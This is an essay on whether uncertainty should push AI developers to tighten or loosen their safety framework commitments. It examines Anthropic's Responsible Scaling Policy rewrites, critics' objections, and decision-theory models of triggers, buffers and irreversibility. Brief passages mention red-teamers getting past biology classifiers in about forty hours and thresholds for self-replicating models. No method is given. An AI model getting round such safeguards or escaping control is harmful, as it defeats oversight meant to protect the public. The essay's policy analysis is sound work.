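# Does Uncertainty Favor Tightening AI Safety Commitments? The Precautionary Reply to Living-Document Frameworks

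## The disagreement over revising safety commitments under uncertainty

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do about those it finds. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar documents within months, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. By December 2025 twelve developers had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Frameworks were voluntary at first, but California, New York and the European Union have since started to require them from the largest developers.

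All twelve developers say in their frameworks how they will update them. They argue that nobody knew, at the time of drafting, which danger thresholds and tests would work, so a framework has to stay open to correction, which sometimes means relaxing a requirement. The precautionary reply to this living-document argument is that the same uncertainty should have led developers to leave themselves more room for error. On this view, if a test works badly, developers should improve the test rather than weaken the rule.

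### How an if-then commitment works

Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. If a model reaches a threshold, the safeguards must be in place before the developer releases the model or, in the stricter versions, trains it any further. Eight developers also describe conditions under which they would halt development.

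Biological weapons are a good example because nearly every framework covers them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential and deploy them. OpenAI's threshold is similar, but OpenAI measures the help against what a novice could have done with 2021 tools.

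No company can directly measure whether a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, because that would require a novice to build one. Developers use indirect tests instead. They compare the model's answers to biology questions with experts' answers, ask it to automate parts of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and run uplift trials, which measure how much better novices do at a related task with the model than without it. Many of these are rule-out tests, meaning that if the model fails, the developer concludes that it lacks the dangerous ability. Passing is much weaker evidence that the model has the ability, because a model can answer hard questions about viruses and still be of little use to someone working in a laboratory.

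The trigger is the test result, or the evaluators' judgment of the results, that makes the developer act as if the model has reached the threshold. A careful developer sets the trigger below the threshold, leaving a gap called a buffer. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer, measured by how much further a model would have to be scaled to reach the threshold.

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and the third, ASL-3, applies to this biological threshold. It includes classifiers (separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers), access controls, payments to outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and security measures against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in May 2025, the company could deploy a model if either the model's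 abilities were far enough from the thresholds or they had passed one and the ASL-3 safeguards were in place.

### The living-document case

Anthropic (2026) defended revision most fully in February 2026, when it announced a complete rewrite of the RSP. It recalled that in September 2023 language models were essentially chat interfaces. The drafters had specified the safeguards for the nearest levels in detail and left the later levels largely blank, hoping to fill them in once they could see what more capable models were like.

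Anthropic's safety tests gave less clear results than the company had hoped. Claude models came to pass most of the biology tests that are quick and easy to run, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't a strong argument that it was high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the evidence remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic calls this condition the "zone of ambiguity".

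When the evidence was uncertain, Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, as a cautious critic would have asked. It describes two other difficulties. Uncertain evidence was a weak basis for persuading governments and rival developers to act, and one company might be unable to build the safeguards that higher levels seemed to require. On the second point, Anthropic cites the research organization RAND, which says its highest standard for protecting model weights is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it rejected that as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It chose instead to separate what it would do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry.

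The policy's record of changes also provides a more general argument. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, reasoning that such tests may miss emerging risks or be too conservative for the danger they are supposed to track. If both kinds of error are likely, a rule that permits corrections in only one direction will leave many errors uncorrected. This is the best argument for two-way recalibration, which means revising a threshold up or down by the same standard of evidence.

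Holden Karnofsky, who led the February rewrite, takes the argument further in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post that gives his own views and not the company's. He argues that any rigid commitment makes the wrong action harder later on if its drafters foresaw the future well, but makes the right action harder if they did not. The less confident they are that a commitment will hold good across circumstances, the more they should worry about making it. It might push a company toward the wrong action, or toward one that adds a little safety but does so much commercial damage that people turn against safety policies in general. Karnofsky thinks it could someday be right for one company alone to pause AI development, and has written privately about when, but he would not promise a pause because he has very low confidence that anyone can specify those circumstances in advance.

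Karnofsky's claim is about what developers should promise, and it leaves them free to act as cautiously as they like when they face a decision. Anthropic added a sentence to its policy in April 2026 to confirm that it may still pause when no rule requires it. Whether a developer would use that freedom is a separate question. Karnofsky grants that people who distrust AI companies have a fair reason to want them bound by commitments, but he objects that those commitments may bind them to the wrong things.

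### The precautionary reply

Set out in steps, the opposing argument runs as follows.

1. Missing a real danger costs far more than raising a false alarm.
2. When the drafters wrote the framework, they did not know at what level of ability the danger begins or how reliably their tests would detect it.
3. When one error costs far more than the other and nobody can tell which is being made, a developer should accept more of the cheaper error. It should therefore set its triggers earlier and its buffers wider.
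4. A faulty test gives no evidence that a model is safe. Its faults are a reason to supplement or sharpen the test, and no reason to relax the requirement that depended on it.

Conclusion: uncertainty at the time of drafting favors tightening a framework, and developers should not cite it as a ground for loosening.

This is a reconstruction. None of the critics below states the whole of it, and some of them would reject a part.

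*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, comes closest to the precautionary reply. It appeared in a series of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but gives only its authors' own views. The essay examines the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as they stood between December 2023 and March 2025. It argues that all five companies plan for the dangers they can already describe and make too little allowance for having missed something. It also says the companies tend to treat an evaluation as an upper bound on what a model can do, when it is a lower bound because users may later draw out more with better techniques.

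Their treatment of OpenAI comes nearest to the third step. OpenAI's 2023 framework let the company investigate a worrying test result and overrule it if it proved a false positive. The company had no matching way to discover a false negative, a dangerous model that the tests had cleared. Lacking one, Collman and colleagues conclude, OpenAI "ought to make highly conservative downstream decisions". They offer a comparison from engineering: old pressure vessels have thicker walls than modern ones because their designers could not yet calculate loads precisely and built in extra strength. (They add that such designs can still fail in ways nobody expected.)

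Collman and colleagues also object to leaving a danger out of safety commitments because it is poorly understood. Anthropic had written that it did not yet understand the persuasive powers of AI models well enough to include them in its commitments. Collman and colleagues would accept the omission if it rested on a reasoned estimate that the risk is small.

They give the reply little support on its fourth step, however. They do not think better tests would rescue the frameworks, because experiments on today's models reveal little about the surprises that much stronger models may bring. The reply calls for a sharper test, whereas they want developers to quantify the total risk, including risks nobody has thought of, and stop if it is too high. They also do not propose that frameworks may change only by becoming stricter. They say xAI's draft needs a complete overhaul rather than updates.

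SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how developers manage risk, criticized Anthropic's October 2024 revision on different grounds. It objected that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with qualitative descriptions, so outsiders had to trust the company where they had previously been able to check it. This objection is about accountability and would apply equally to a strict but vague policy. A LessWrong commenter responding to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* came closer to the question of uncertainty, asking why Anthropic needed more flexibility when, after a year of experience, it presumably knew more about the risks. The commenter accepted that some flexibility was warranted, but disliked a process in which staff design the tests as they go and send the results to a chief executive with every incentive to deploy. One answer is that a year of testing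 may mainly show a company how little it can learn from its tests. Anthropic gave roughly this reason when it dropped the sixfold figure for its buffer, explaining that the science was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. According to the precautionary reply, the same discovery is a reason to choose a larger buffer.

Much of the anger at the 2026 rewrite was about broken promises rather than how to respond to uncertainty. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. In the discussion under Karnofsky's post, one critic recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company in advance. Breaking a promise is wrong in itself, whether the evidence of danger has since grown stronger or weaker. The same critic also argues that because the tests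 failed and no clear evaluations exist to trigger conditional commitments, campaigners should give up on such commitments and press for direct limits on AI development now, a conclusion that supports neither side.

### Four uncertainties under one name

The disagreement involves at least four separate uncertainties, which people on both sides speak of as one. The cautious choice is not the same for all of them.

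One uncertainty is how much help a novice needs before a biological catastrophe becomes appreciably more likely. If danger rises steadily with a single ability, this uncertainty is a good reason to set the threshold lower. But danger may depend on several abilities. Collman and colleagues note that deep practical knowledge of biology, a strong general capacity to learn new skills, or skill in long-range planning and delegation might each be enough to enable an engineered pathogen. A developer that measures only biological knowledge could lower its threshold a long way and still miss a model that is dangerous because of its skill in planning and delegation.

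The precautionary reply is strongest when it questions whether the test detects the ability. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its 2024 evaluations left out basic methods of eliciting a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. Still, a wider buffer is a sensible allowance for omissions like these, because they are known to push the measured score below the true ability.

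Another uncertainty is whether the safeguard works. Commenters under Karnofsky's post had a small dispute about this over Anthropic's biology classifiers. One critic guessed that a determined user could get past the protections on any model in about ten hours, but his example concerned a chemical weapon, which the classifiers did not then cover. Testers who later got past the biology classifiers estimated that the work took around forty hours, and said that Anthropic had patched the hole after they reported it. An earlier trigger would put the same doubtful safeguard in place sooner without resolving a dispute like this. Caution here means strengthening the safeguard, or holding the model back until a stronger one exists.

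The last doubt is whether the commitment does more good than harm. In its first account of such policies, in 2023, METR warned that risk could rise if careful developers slow down and careless ones do not, and it suggested that developers include an escape clause. Anthropic now gives the same concern as its main reason for no longer promising the costliest safeguards unilaterally. Karnofsky adds that, in his view, unattainable requirements also distorted the assessment of risk inside the company. If such harms are possible, a strict commitment could itself reduce safety, so its defenders have to show, for that particular commitment, that a false alarm would do less harm than a missed danger.

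Seen this way, the two camps contradict each other less often than they appear to. Collman and colleagues ask developers to estimate the chance of failing to anticipate, detect or mitigate a danger, which covers the first three doubts. They also weigh benefits, but those of a developer's whole enterprise rather than of a single commitment. Karnofsky focuses almost entirely on the last doubt. He does not suggest that Anthropic should have waited for proof before switching on its biological safeguards in May 2025, and he counts the resulting protection against misuse as a partial success. The two camps do disagree when a developer cannot put the required safeguard in place and can keep its commitment only by stopping.

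### Starting strict and staying strict

The precautionary reply also claims that a developer drafting commitments under uncertainty should start strict, with early triggers and wide buffers. It then makes a much stronger claim, that the developer should afterwards revise only toward strictness. The four steps support the weaker claim reasonably well, at least where the safeguard is affordable and does little harm if it proves unnecessary. Anthropic's handling of biological risk in 2025 fits that claim well.

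The strong claim does not follow, and the reasoning behind the weak one undermines it. If a buffer is wide because its drafters knew little, it should shrink as they learn more. Engineers made pressure vessels thinner once they could calculate the loads. Anthropic's first policy set a threshold for models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help. The company has said it chose the level partly to have some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. A year later it judged that abilities at that level did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. Outsiders may doubt that judgment. But a rule that forbade the change even if the judgment was correct would need a justification other than uncertainty, because the uncertainty on that point would be gone.

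The most likely basis for a flat prohibition on loosening commitments is distrust of developers, who profit from loosening and usually hold the evidence. A flat prohibition is also easier to police than a rule that allows loosening for good reasons. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI, describe the kind of change such a prohibition would guard against. They find that Anthropic's February rewrite lowered none of its existing safeguards but reversed the starting point for future ones. Anthropic previously started from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors did not match it. It now starts from a lower level and raises it if competitors raise theirs, or if Anthropic has a clear lead. Williams and Freund think this makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They still came to view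 the rewrite favorably overall, because they would rather have a developer be honest about its constraints than keep commitments it will not follow in practice.

A ban on loosening would also change what developers write initially. Karnofsky says he thought of the original RSP as a first version and would have pushed for a far less ambitious one if he had expected people to treat any later relaxation as dishonorable. If other drafters reason as he does, the strong claim undercuts the weak one, because a company that knows it can never raise a threshold has good reason to set it high at the start.

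## Decision theory: how unequal costs of error set a threshold

According to the precautionary reply, developers should lean toward false alarms when a missed danger would be far worse. Economists who study forecasting have calculated how far to lean. Their results support starting strict, but also imply that a developer who does so should expect to relax later. For some kinds of catastrophe, the results reverse the advice.

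### Where to put the trigger

Suppose an AI model becomes dangerous at a level of ability, T, that nobody knows exactly. The developer must choose a trigger, c. The developer's beliefs about T form a probability distribution, F, so F(c) is the probability that T is at or below c.

If c is below T, the safeguards come early. The developer delays releases, the model refuses legitimate biologists' questions, and engineers build protections that nobody needs yet. Let the loss be a for each unit of ability between c and T. If c is above T, the model is dangerous and unprotected while its ability is between T and c. Let the loss in this case be b per unit.

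Now raise the trigger by one small unit. With probability F(c) the danger has already begun, and the change adds b to the cost. With probability 1 − F(c) the danger still lies ahead, and the change saves a. Raising the trigger pays until the expected saving equals the expected addition:

a(1 − F(c)) = bF(c), and therefore F(c) = a / (a + b).

The developer should put the trigger where the probability that danger has already begun is a/(a + b). Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, derive this rule for economic forecasts. For a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the rule becomes

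c = mean + standard deviation × Φ⁻¹(a / (a + b)),

where the standard deviation measures the spread of the curve and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations above or below the mean.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose T is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and lateness costs nine times as much as earliness, so that b = 9a. The developer should then accept a one-in-ten chance of being late, which puts the best trigger 1.28 standard deviations below the mean. That is 87.2 if the standard deviation is 10 and 74.4 if it is 20, so doubling the spread doubles the buffer between the trigger and the mean. At the wider spread, moving the trigger from 100 to 74.4 reduces the expected cost from 79.8a to 35.1a.

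If the two errors are equally bad, the best trigger stays at 100 however uncertain the estimate is. If acting too early were worse than acting too late, more uncertainty would push the trigger above 100. The ratio of the costs therefore determines whether the trigger belongs above or below the best estimate, and the amount of uncertainty determines how far.

The reply therefore depends heavily on its premise that the costs are very unequal. With a standard deviation of 20, a cost ratio of 99 to 1 gives a trigger of 53.5, and a ratio of 2 to 1 gives 91.4. In these terms, Karnofsky's worry that a badly chosen commitment can do harm amounts to a claim that *a* is larger than the critics suppose.

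The four uncertainties in the dispute affect the trigger differently. Doubt about where the danger begins and doubt about whether the tests detect it both increase the spread, which widens the buffer. Doubt about whether the commitment does more good than harm is doubt about the costs, and it does not widen the buffer. As long as the costs do not depend on T, only their averages enter the calculation, so a developer who is very unsure of a should choose the same trigger as one who is certain that a equals its average. Doubt about the safeguard narrows the buffer. If a safeguard prevents only half the harm, delaying it does half as much harm, and with a standard deviation of 20 its best trigger rises from 74.4 to 81.8.

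### How the trigger should move as evidence arrives

Suppose a developer has assumed a standard deviation of 10, then discovers that its tests add an independent error with a standard deviation of 17.3. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total standard deviation is now 20, and the trigger should come down from 87.2 to 74.4. Leaving it at 87.2 would raise the expected cost from 35.1a to 44.4a. Here the precautionary reply is right that finding out a test is unreliable is a reason to tighten. If the test also errs in a known direction, as some of Anthropic's did in 2024, the developer should lower the trigger further by the likely size of the bias.

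By the same arithmetic, less uncertainty justifies a higher trigger. Suppose better tests narrow the spread from 20 to 10 and leave the best estimate at 100. The trigger should then rise from 74.4 to 87.2. Keeping it at 74.4 would give an expected loss of 25.8a, compared with 17.5a at 87.2. This is awkward for the view that developers should respond to bad tests only by sharpening them, because sharper tests narrow the spread and so give developers a reason to loosen the trigger.

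Christoffersen and Diebold also examine forecasters who adjust for unequal costs by a fixed amount, ignoring changes in the spread. When the spread is small enough, these forecasters do worse than they would with no adjustment. In the illustration, this happens if the trigger stays at 74.4 when the standard deviation falls below about 6.4. A buffer of constant size, such as the sixfold one in Anthropic's first policy, can have the same problem.

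New evidence will usually move the best estimate of T as well as narrow the spread, but a developer with unbiased forecasts cannot expect the estimate to move, on average, toward danger or toward safety. If it expects next year's tests to lower its estimate from 100 to an average of 90, it already has reason to adopt 90 today. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, assume this in their analysis of the precautionary principle. In their model, the average of the beliefs scientists might later hold, weighted by probability, equals the belief they hold now. One direction can still be more likely than the other. An estimate of 100 might have a three-in-four chance of rising to 110 and a one-in-four chance of falling to 70, which still averages 100.

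A trigger differs from an estimate because it includes a buffer, and a developer can predict that the buffer will shrink. For example, the developer whose spread is 20 knows that its planned tests will cut the spread to 10. Its future estimate of T, as seen now, is a normal variable with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 17.3. Its future trigger will be 12.8 below that estimate, so the trigger will average 87.2, compared with 74.4 today. There is a 77 percent chance that the developer should loosen its trigger after the tests, and a 23 percent chance that the results will be bad enough that it should tighten it.

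Outsiders therefore cannot infer from a raised threshold alone that the developer has lost its resolve or misread the evidence. They would need to know whether the range of uncertainty had really narrowed.

In the illustration, a developer who may revise in both directions has an expected cost of 17.5a after the tests, compared with 35.1a for one who never revises. A developer who may only tighten has an expected cost of about 29.4a, so a rule against loosening loses roughly two-thirds of the reduction the tests make possible. These figures assume an honest developer, and the strong claim, that revisions should go only toward strictness, needs some further premise to overcome them.

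Distrust of the developer could supply that premise. Gollier and colleagues close their paper by suggesting that the precautionary principle might guard against opportunism by decision-makers whom society cannot monitor well, though they leave the idea for later research. In the illustration, a developer free to revise would cause as much loss as the ban if it always put its trigger about 9.7 units too high, using up three-quarters of the proper buffer. The ban is better only if the bias is larger than that. This comparison favors the ban by assuming that a developer who cannot be trusted to loosen fairly will still tighten whenever the evidence requires it.

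### When more uncertainty favors a later trigger

The derivation so far assumes that greater lateness does more harm. That assumption suits a danger that grows with the model's ability, but it suits a single catastrophe less well, since the damage may be much the same whether the model crossed the line by a little or a lot.

Suppose instead that any lateness costs a fixed amount, L. Lowering the trigger by one unit then costs a if the danger lies further on, which has probability 1 − F(c). It saves L only if the danger begins within that particular unit, which has probability f(c), the height of the bell curve at that point. The best trigger solves

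f(c) / (1 − F(c)) = a / L.

Statisticians call the left side the hazard rate. It is the chance that danger begins in the next unit of ability, given that it has not begun already. With L = 100a and everything else as before, the results are:

| Standard deviation of T | Best trigger if lateness costs 9a per unit | Best trigger if lateness costs a fixed 100a | Chance of being late with the fixed cost |
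|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87.2 | 83 | 5% |
| 20 | 74.4 | 75 | 10% |
| 60 | 23.1 | 80 | 37% |
| 100 | −28.2 | 130 | 62% |

The scale has no natural zero, so a negative trigger is a very early one. When the cost grows with lateness, every increase in uncertainty lowers the trigger. With a fixed cost, the trigger falls to a little above 70 as the standard deviation rises to about 35, then climbs. It exceeds the best estimate of the danger once the standard deviation passes 80.

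Suppose a developer whose trigger is at 100 considers lowering it by one unit. With a standard deviation of 20, the chance that the danger begins inside that unit is about 2 percent, so the developer avoids an expected loss of 2a and gives up 0.5a. With a standard deviation of 100, the chance is only 0.4 percent, so the developer avoids an expected loss of 0.4a but still gives up 0.5a. When the danger could begin almost anywhere, lowering the trigger by any one unit is unlikely to make a difference.

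In *Resilience, Uncertainty, and the Role of Economics in Ecosystem Management*, Brozović and Schlenker (2007) find the same pattern in a more elaborate model, where a manager decides how much pollution to allow into an ecosystem, such as a lake, that switches to a worse state above some threshold. As the manager becomes less sure where the threshold is, the best policy can at first become more cautious, but with enough uncertainty it becomes less cautious, because expensive cuts in pollution barely change the probability of crossing the threshold. The ecosystem in the model can recover, and Brozović and Schlenker expect that a manager facing an irreversible change would have more reason to avoid it.

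Earlier studies by Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel found instead that greater uncertainty always makes the best policy more cautious when crossing the threshold brings an immediate but reversible penalty. Brozović and Schlenker say the results differ because those studies represent greater uncertainty as an increase in the hazard rate. In the illustration above, widening the bell curve raises the hazard rate far below 100 but lowers it near 100, so the effect on the trigger depends on where the developer starts.

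Because of this reversal, learning more can justify either tightening or loosening a trigger. A developer who narrows the standard deviation from 100 to 20 should tighten its trigger from 130 to 75, but if further work narrows it to 10, the developer should loosen the trigger to 83. *Optimal management of an ecosystem with an unknown threshold* (2011), the published version of the paper, uses this to explain why regulators give conflicting advice. One wants immediate cuts until the science improves, while another wants to put off costly cuts until then. They can agree about the goals and how the ecosystem works, and still disagree because they began with different degrees of uncertainty. Some of the disagreement over safety frameworks may have the same cause.

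Defenders of the precautionary reply can reasonably answer that L may be enormous. If L is 1,000a instead of 100a, the trigger keeps falling until the standard deviation reaches about 350, and does not rise past the best estimate until the standard deviation is about 800. For a safeguard like a classifier, which costs little compared with an engineered pandemic, the reversal probably requires too much uncertainty to matter. It is a more serious possibility for a halt to development, where the two camps disagree most, because an early trigger then costs far more and the ratio of L to a is smaller.

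### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

A developer can often act cautiously now, learn something, and choose again. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that the chance to learn and choose again gives an advantage to whichever action leaves the other possible.

Suppose the owner of a wild valley can build a dam worth 100. If left alone, the valley will turn out to be worth either 0 or 180, with equal chances. Without further information, the owner should build, since 100 is more than the valley's average value of 90. Now suppose a survey will reveal the valley's value within a year, and waiting costs 5. Half the time the owner will keep a valley worth 180, and half the time the owner will build the dam. The average is 140, or 135 after the cost of waiting. The owner should therefore wait, even though the dam looked better than the valley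 and even if the owner has no particular dislike of risk.

Economists call the gain from this kind of delay quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible action. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies. Developers who expect much better tests next year therefore have a reason to hold the weights back even if they don't believe the model is dangerous.

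But the value of waiting comes from being able to build if the news is good. If a law forbade the owner to build after choosing to wait, waiting would be worth at most 90, and the owner would build the dam immediately. Karnofsky reasoned the same way when he said that a stigma on relaxing the RSP would have led him to push for a less ambitious one.

The example is simple because building is all-or-nothing and only the dam is irreversible. In more complicated cases, economists disagree about how often the prospect of learning favors caution today. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives a general condition, which Gollier and colleagues restate for a society that consumes something possibly toxic. Better information will reduce consumption today if the effect of one more unit on future welfare, plotted against the probabilities people assign to the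 risk, curves downward. The condition is exact, but it is often hard to tell whether it holds.

In Gollier and colleagues' model, damage depends on people's total consumption over two periods, and scientists may learn between the periods how toxic the substance is. The prospect of learning has two opposing effects on how much people consume now. They will be able to match their later consumption to the true risk, which makes them better off on average and gives them less reason to hold back now. But their later exposure will depend on what the scientists find, which makes the future more variable and leads prudent people to save more.

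Which effect is larger depends on the shape of the utility function v, which measures how much people value consumption. Risk aversion is A = −v″/v′, and prudence, the strength of the urge to save against uncertainty, is P = −v‴/v″. Expected learning favors caution only if P > 2A. For the common utility functions with constant relative risk aversion γ, A = γ/x and P = (γ + 1)/x at consumption x, so the condition becomes γ < 1. Published estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100. When Gollier and colleagues simulated the model with γ at 0.5, their highest rate of learning cut present consumption from 10 to 4, or to below 2 if people also could not undo past consumption. With γ at 2 and no such irreversibility, the prospect of learning made people consume more.

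For all utility functions outside a fairly narrow class, learning favors caution in some circumstances but not in others. Other economists think the older result holds more broadly. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, concludes that irreversibility favors keeping options open in more cases than economists generally recognize, though the effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. Neither side's work shows that a developer must be stricter today merely because it expects to know more tomorrow. The case for being stricter is much better when the developer's next step cannot be reversed.

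Precautions can also be irreversible. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, compares the risk of permanent environmental damage with the risk of spending money that can't be recovered on pollution controls that prove unnecessary. Uncertainty about the environment is a reason to pollute less now, but uncertainty about the controls is a reason to build fewer of them. According to Gollier and colleagues, precautionary policies are no longer best in Kolstad's model when the controls are hard to undo.

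In a second paper from the same year, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, Kolstad found that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one. Safety commitments also differ in how easily they can be reversed. A developer can switch off a classifier that proves unnecessary, so adopting one early rules out few later options. During a long halt, a developer may lose its researchers and its lead over less careful rivals, and it cannot count on regaining either when it resumes work. A rule against loosening makes the classifier more like the halt, because the developer would have to keep running it even after learning that it was unnecessary.

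### Fat tails

The most ambitious argument for caution from decision theory concerns extreme outcomes. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) starts from the fact that researchers must estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data, so the true spread might be much larger than the estimate. Allowing for that possibility gives the distribution a fat tail, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. Disasters far outside experience are still rare, but much less rare than a bell curve would imply.

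Weitzman combines the fat tail with a standard assumption about welfare, that losses become unboundedly bad as consumption approaches zero. The harm from worse disasters then rises faster than their probability falls, so the expected loss is infinite. He calls this the dismal theorem. To get a finite answer, he has to limit how bad the end of civilization could be, and the answer then depends heavily on that limit, which nobody knows much about. He roughly estimated a 5 percent chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He thinks anyone who leaves such possibilities out of a cost-benefit analysis must justify doing so.

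The effect of a fat tail on a trigger depends on how unequal the costs of error are. Suppose the developer in the first illustration knows that T is centered on 100 but has estimated the spread of 10 from only three observations. The correct distribution is then Student's t with three degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the bell curve. If lateness costs nine times as much as earliness, switching from the bell curve to this distribution lowers the best trigger only from 87.2 to 83.6. If lateness costs 999 times as much, the switch lowers it from 69.1 to −2.1. If the costs are that unequal, the best trigger depends heavily on the shape of the tail, and tests of ordinary models provide very little evidence about that shape.

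William Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, showed in reply that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk (*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, 2010). He then looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and found the tail too thin to produce the theorem's result unless people were more averse to risk than economists normally observe. This evidence is weaker for an unprecedented event, such as an AI catastrophe, than for the wars and commodity shocks that dominate his data.

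He objects to infinite losses without relying on history. A society that regarded zero consumption as infinitely bad would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of impact, and no society behaves that way. If the worst outcome is extremely bad but not infinitely so, ordinary cost-benefit analysis still works, although unlikely, extreme outcomes may dominate the result.

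Nordhaus also points out that the theorem contains no policies. It concerns how bad the future may be, but a decision-maker needs to know how much a particular action would change that. If no available policy could prevent the very worst outcomes, they should not affect the choice among policies. The trigger example shows that one choice can be better than another even when the expected cost of both is infinite. Suppose the developer had estimated the spread from a single observation. The tail would then be so fat that extreme earliness and extreme lateness would each add an infinite amount to the expected cost, wherever the trigger was set. The difference in cost between any two triggers would still be finite, and with b = 9a the best trigger would be 69.2.

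Both economists thought machines might be among the cases to worry about. Weitzman put "runaway computer systems" on a short list of possible catastrophes, though he judged climate change more pressing, and Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement". Weitzman wanted analysts to decide case by case how far his "generalized precautionary principle" applies, based on how much they know. He worried less about large asteroids because astronomers know a good deal about their orbits and how often they have struck before. That knowledge thins the tail directly. A developer who wants to raise a trigger for a catastrophic risk needs something comparable, such as evidence that a novice still can't complete an essential step toward a weapon, even with the model's help. Another year of test scores from the middle of the range could make the apparent spread much narrower but leave the tail almost as fat.

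## Precautionary principles and the problem of risks on both sides

Using decision theory requires estimates of how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be, and developers often have no good figures for either. Precautionary principles, which grew out of environmental law, are supposed to guide people in that position. Three ideas go by that name, and they have different consequences for a developer who wants to loosen a threshold.

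### Three ideas of precaution

Under Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not postpone "cost-effective measures" just because the science is uncertain. The principle does not specify how much action is enough. Anthropic met this standard when it activated its biological safeguards in May 2025, and Karnofsky's doubts about rigid promises are also compatible with it.

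The second idea concerns who bears the burden of proof. The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle*, published by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), puts it on the proponent of a risky activity instead of the public. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on the statement in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference center in Wisconsin. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the proponent need only meet some agreed standard, though people often misread this as a demand for proof of absolute safety. Requiring a company to show that its product is safe also gives it a reason to study the product, which it has a reason to avoid if it can keep selling until somebody proves harm.

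The Wingspread rule would keep a safety framework's threshold where it is until the developer produced evidence for raising it. Uncertainty about whether the old threshold was right would not count as evidence. That supports the precautionary reply's claim that a faulty test is no reason to relax a requirement. But the rule permits loosening when the developer has good evidence. Toxicologists work this way. They commonly divide the dose that animals tolerate by 100 to get a safe dose for people, and the philosophers who defend such margins describe them as defaults, to be replaced when better information arrives.

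The third idea is to choose the option with the best worst case, a rule that decision theorists call maximin.

### The best worst case

Maximin is a decision rule that doesn't use probabilities. The decision-maker compares the worst possible outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied without limits, the rule gives absurd results. A decision-maker following it would choose an option worth either 6 or 7 over one worth either 5 or 15, even if the 15 were 99 percent certain.

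In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed four conditions, adapted from John Rawls, under which maximin is reasonable. He thinks that buying insurance satisfies them, and that people who argue about precaution and climate change are really arguing about whether the conditions hold. People who argue about a proposal to raise a threshold are also arguing about whether they hold.

His first condition is that nobody can reliably estimate how likely the outcomes are. Whether a revision meets this condition depends on why it was made. A developer that raises its biological threshold because test results were unclear still cannot say how likely a catastrophe is, so the condition holds. If careful studies have shown that models at the old threshold give novices too little help to matter, the condition fails and maximin no longer applies.

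Second, the decision-makers must care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the guaranteed minimum. A looser rule on classifiers would spare biologists some refusals and save the developer some computing, which are small benefits compared with the harm of a pandemic. Avoiding a long pause would bring much larger benefits. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, uses slower AI research as an example of a hard comparison, because it might help prevent human extinction or delay large improvements in millions of lives.

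Gardiner also requires that the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes and that the option maximin picks guarantee an acceptable minimum. Keeping a classifier that proves unnecessary is tolerable. But if a company pauses alone, the worst case may be a catastrophe that somebody else causes, in which case pausing would not guarantee an acceptable minimum.

The last condition is that the outcomes be realistic. Hopster finds that scholars of precaution, who agree on little else, agree that a threat must be a real possibility and not a far-fetched fantasy. Developers concede that biological weapons meet this condition by writing thresholds for them. Anthropic's placeholder threshold for self-replicating models was weaker evidence of a realistic threat.

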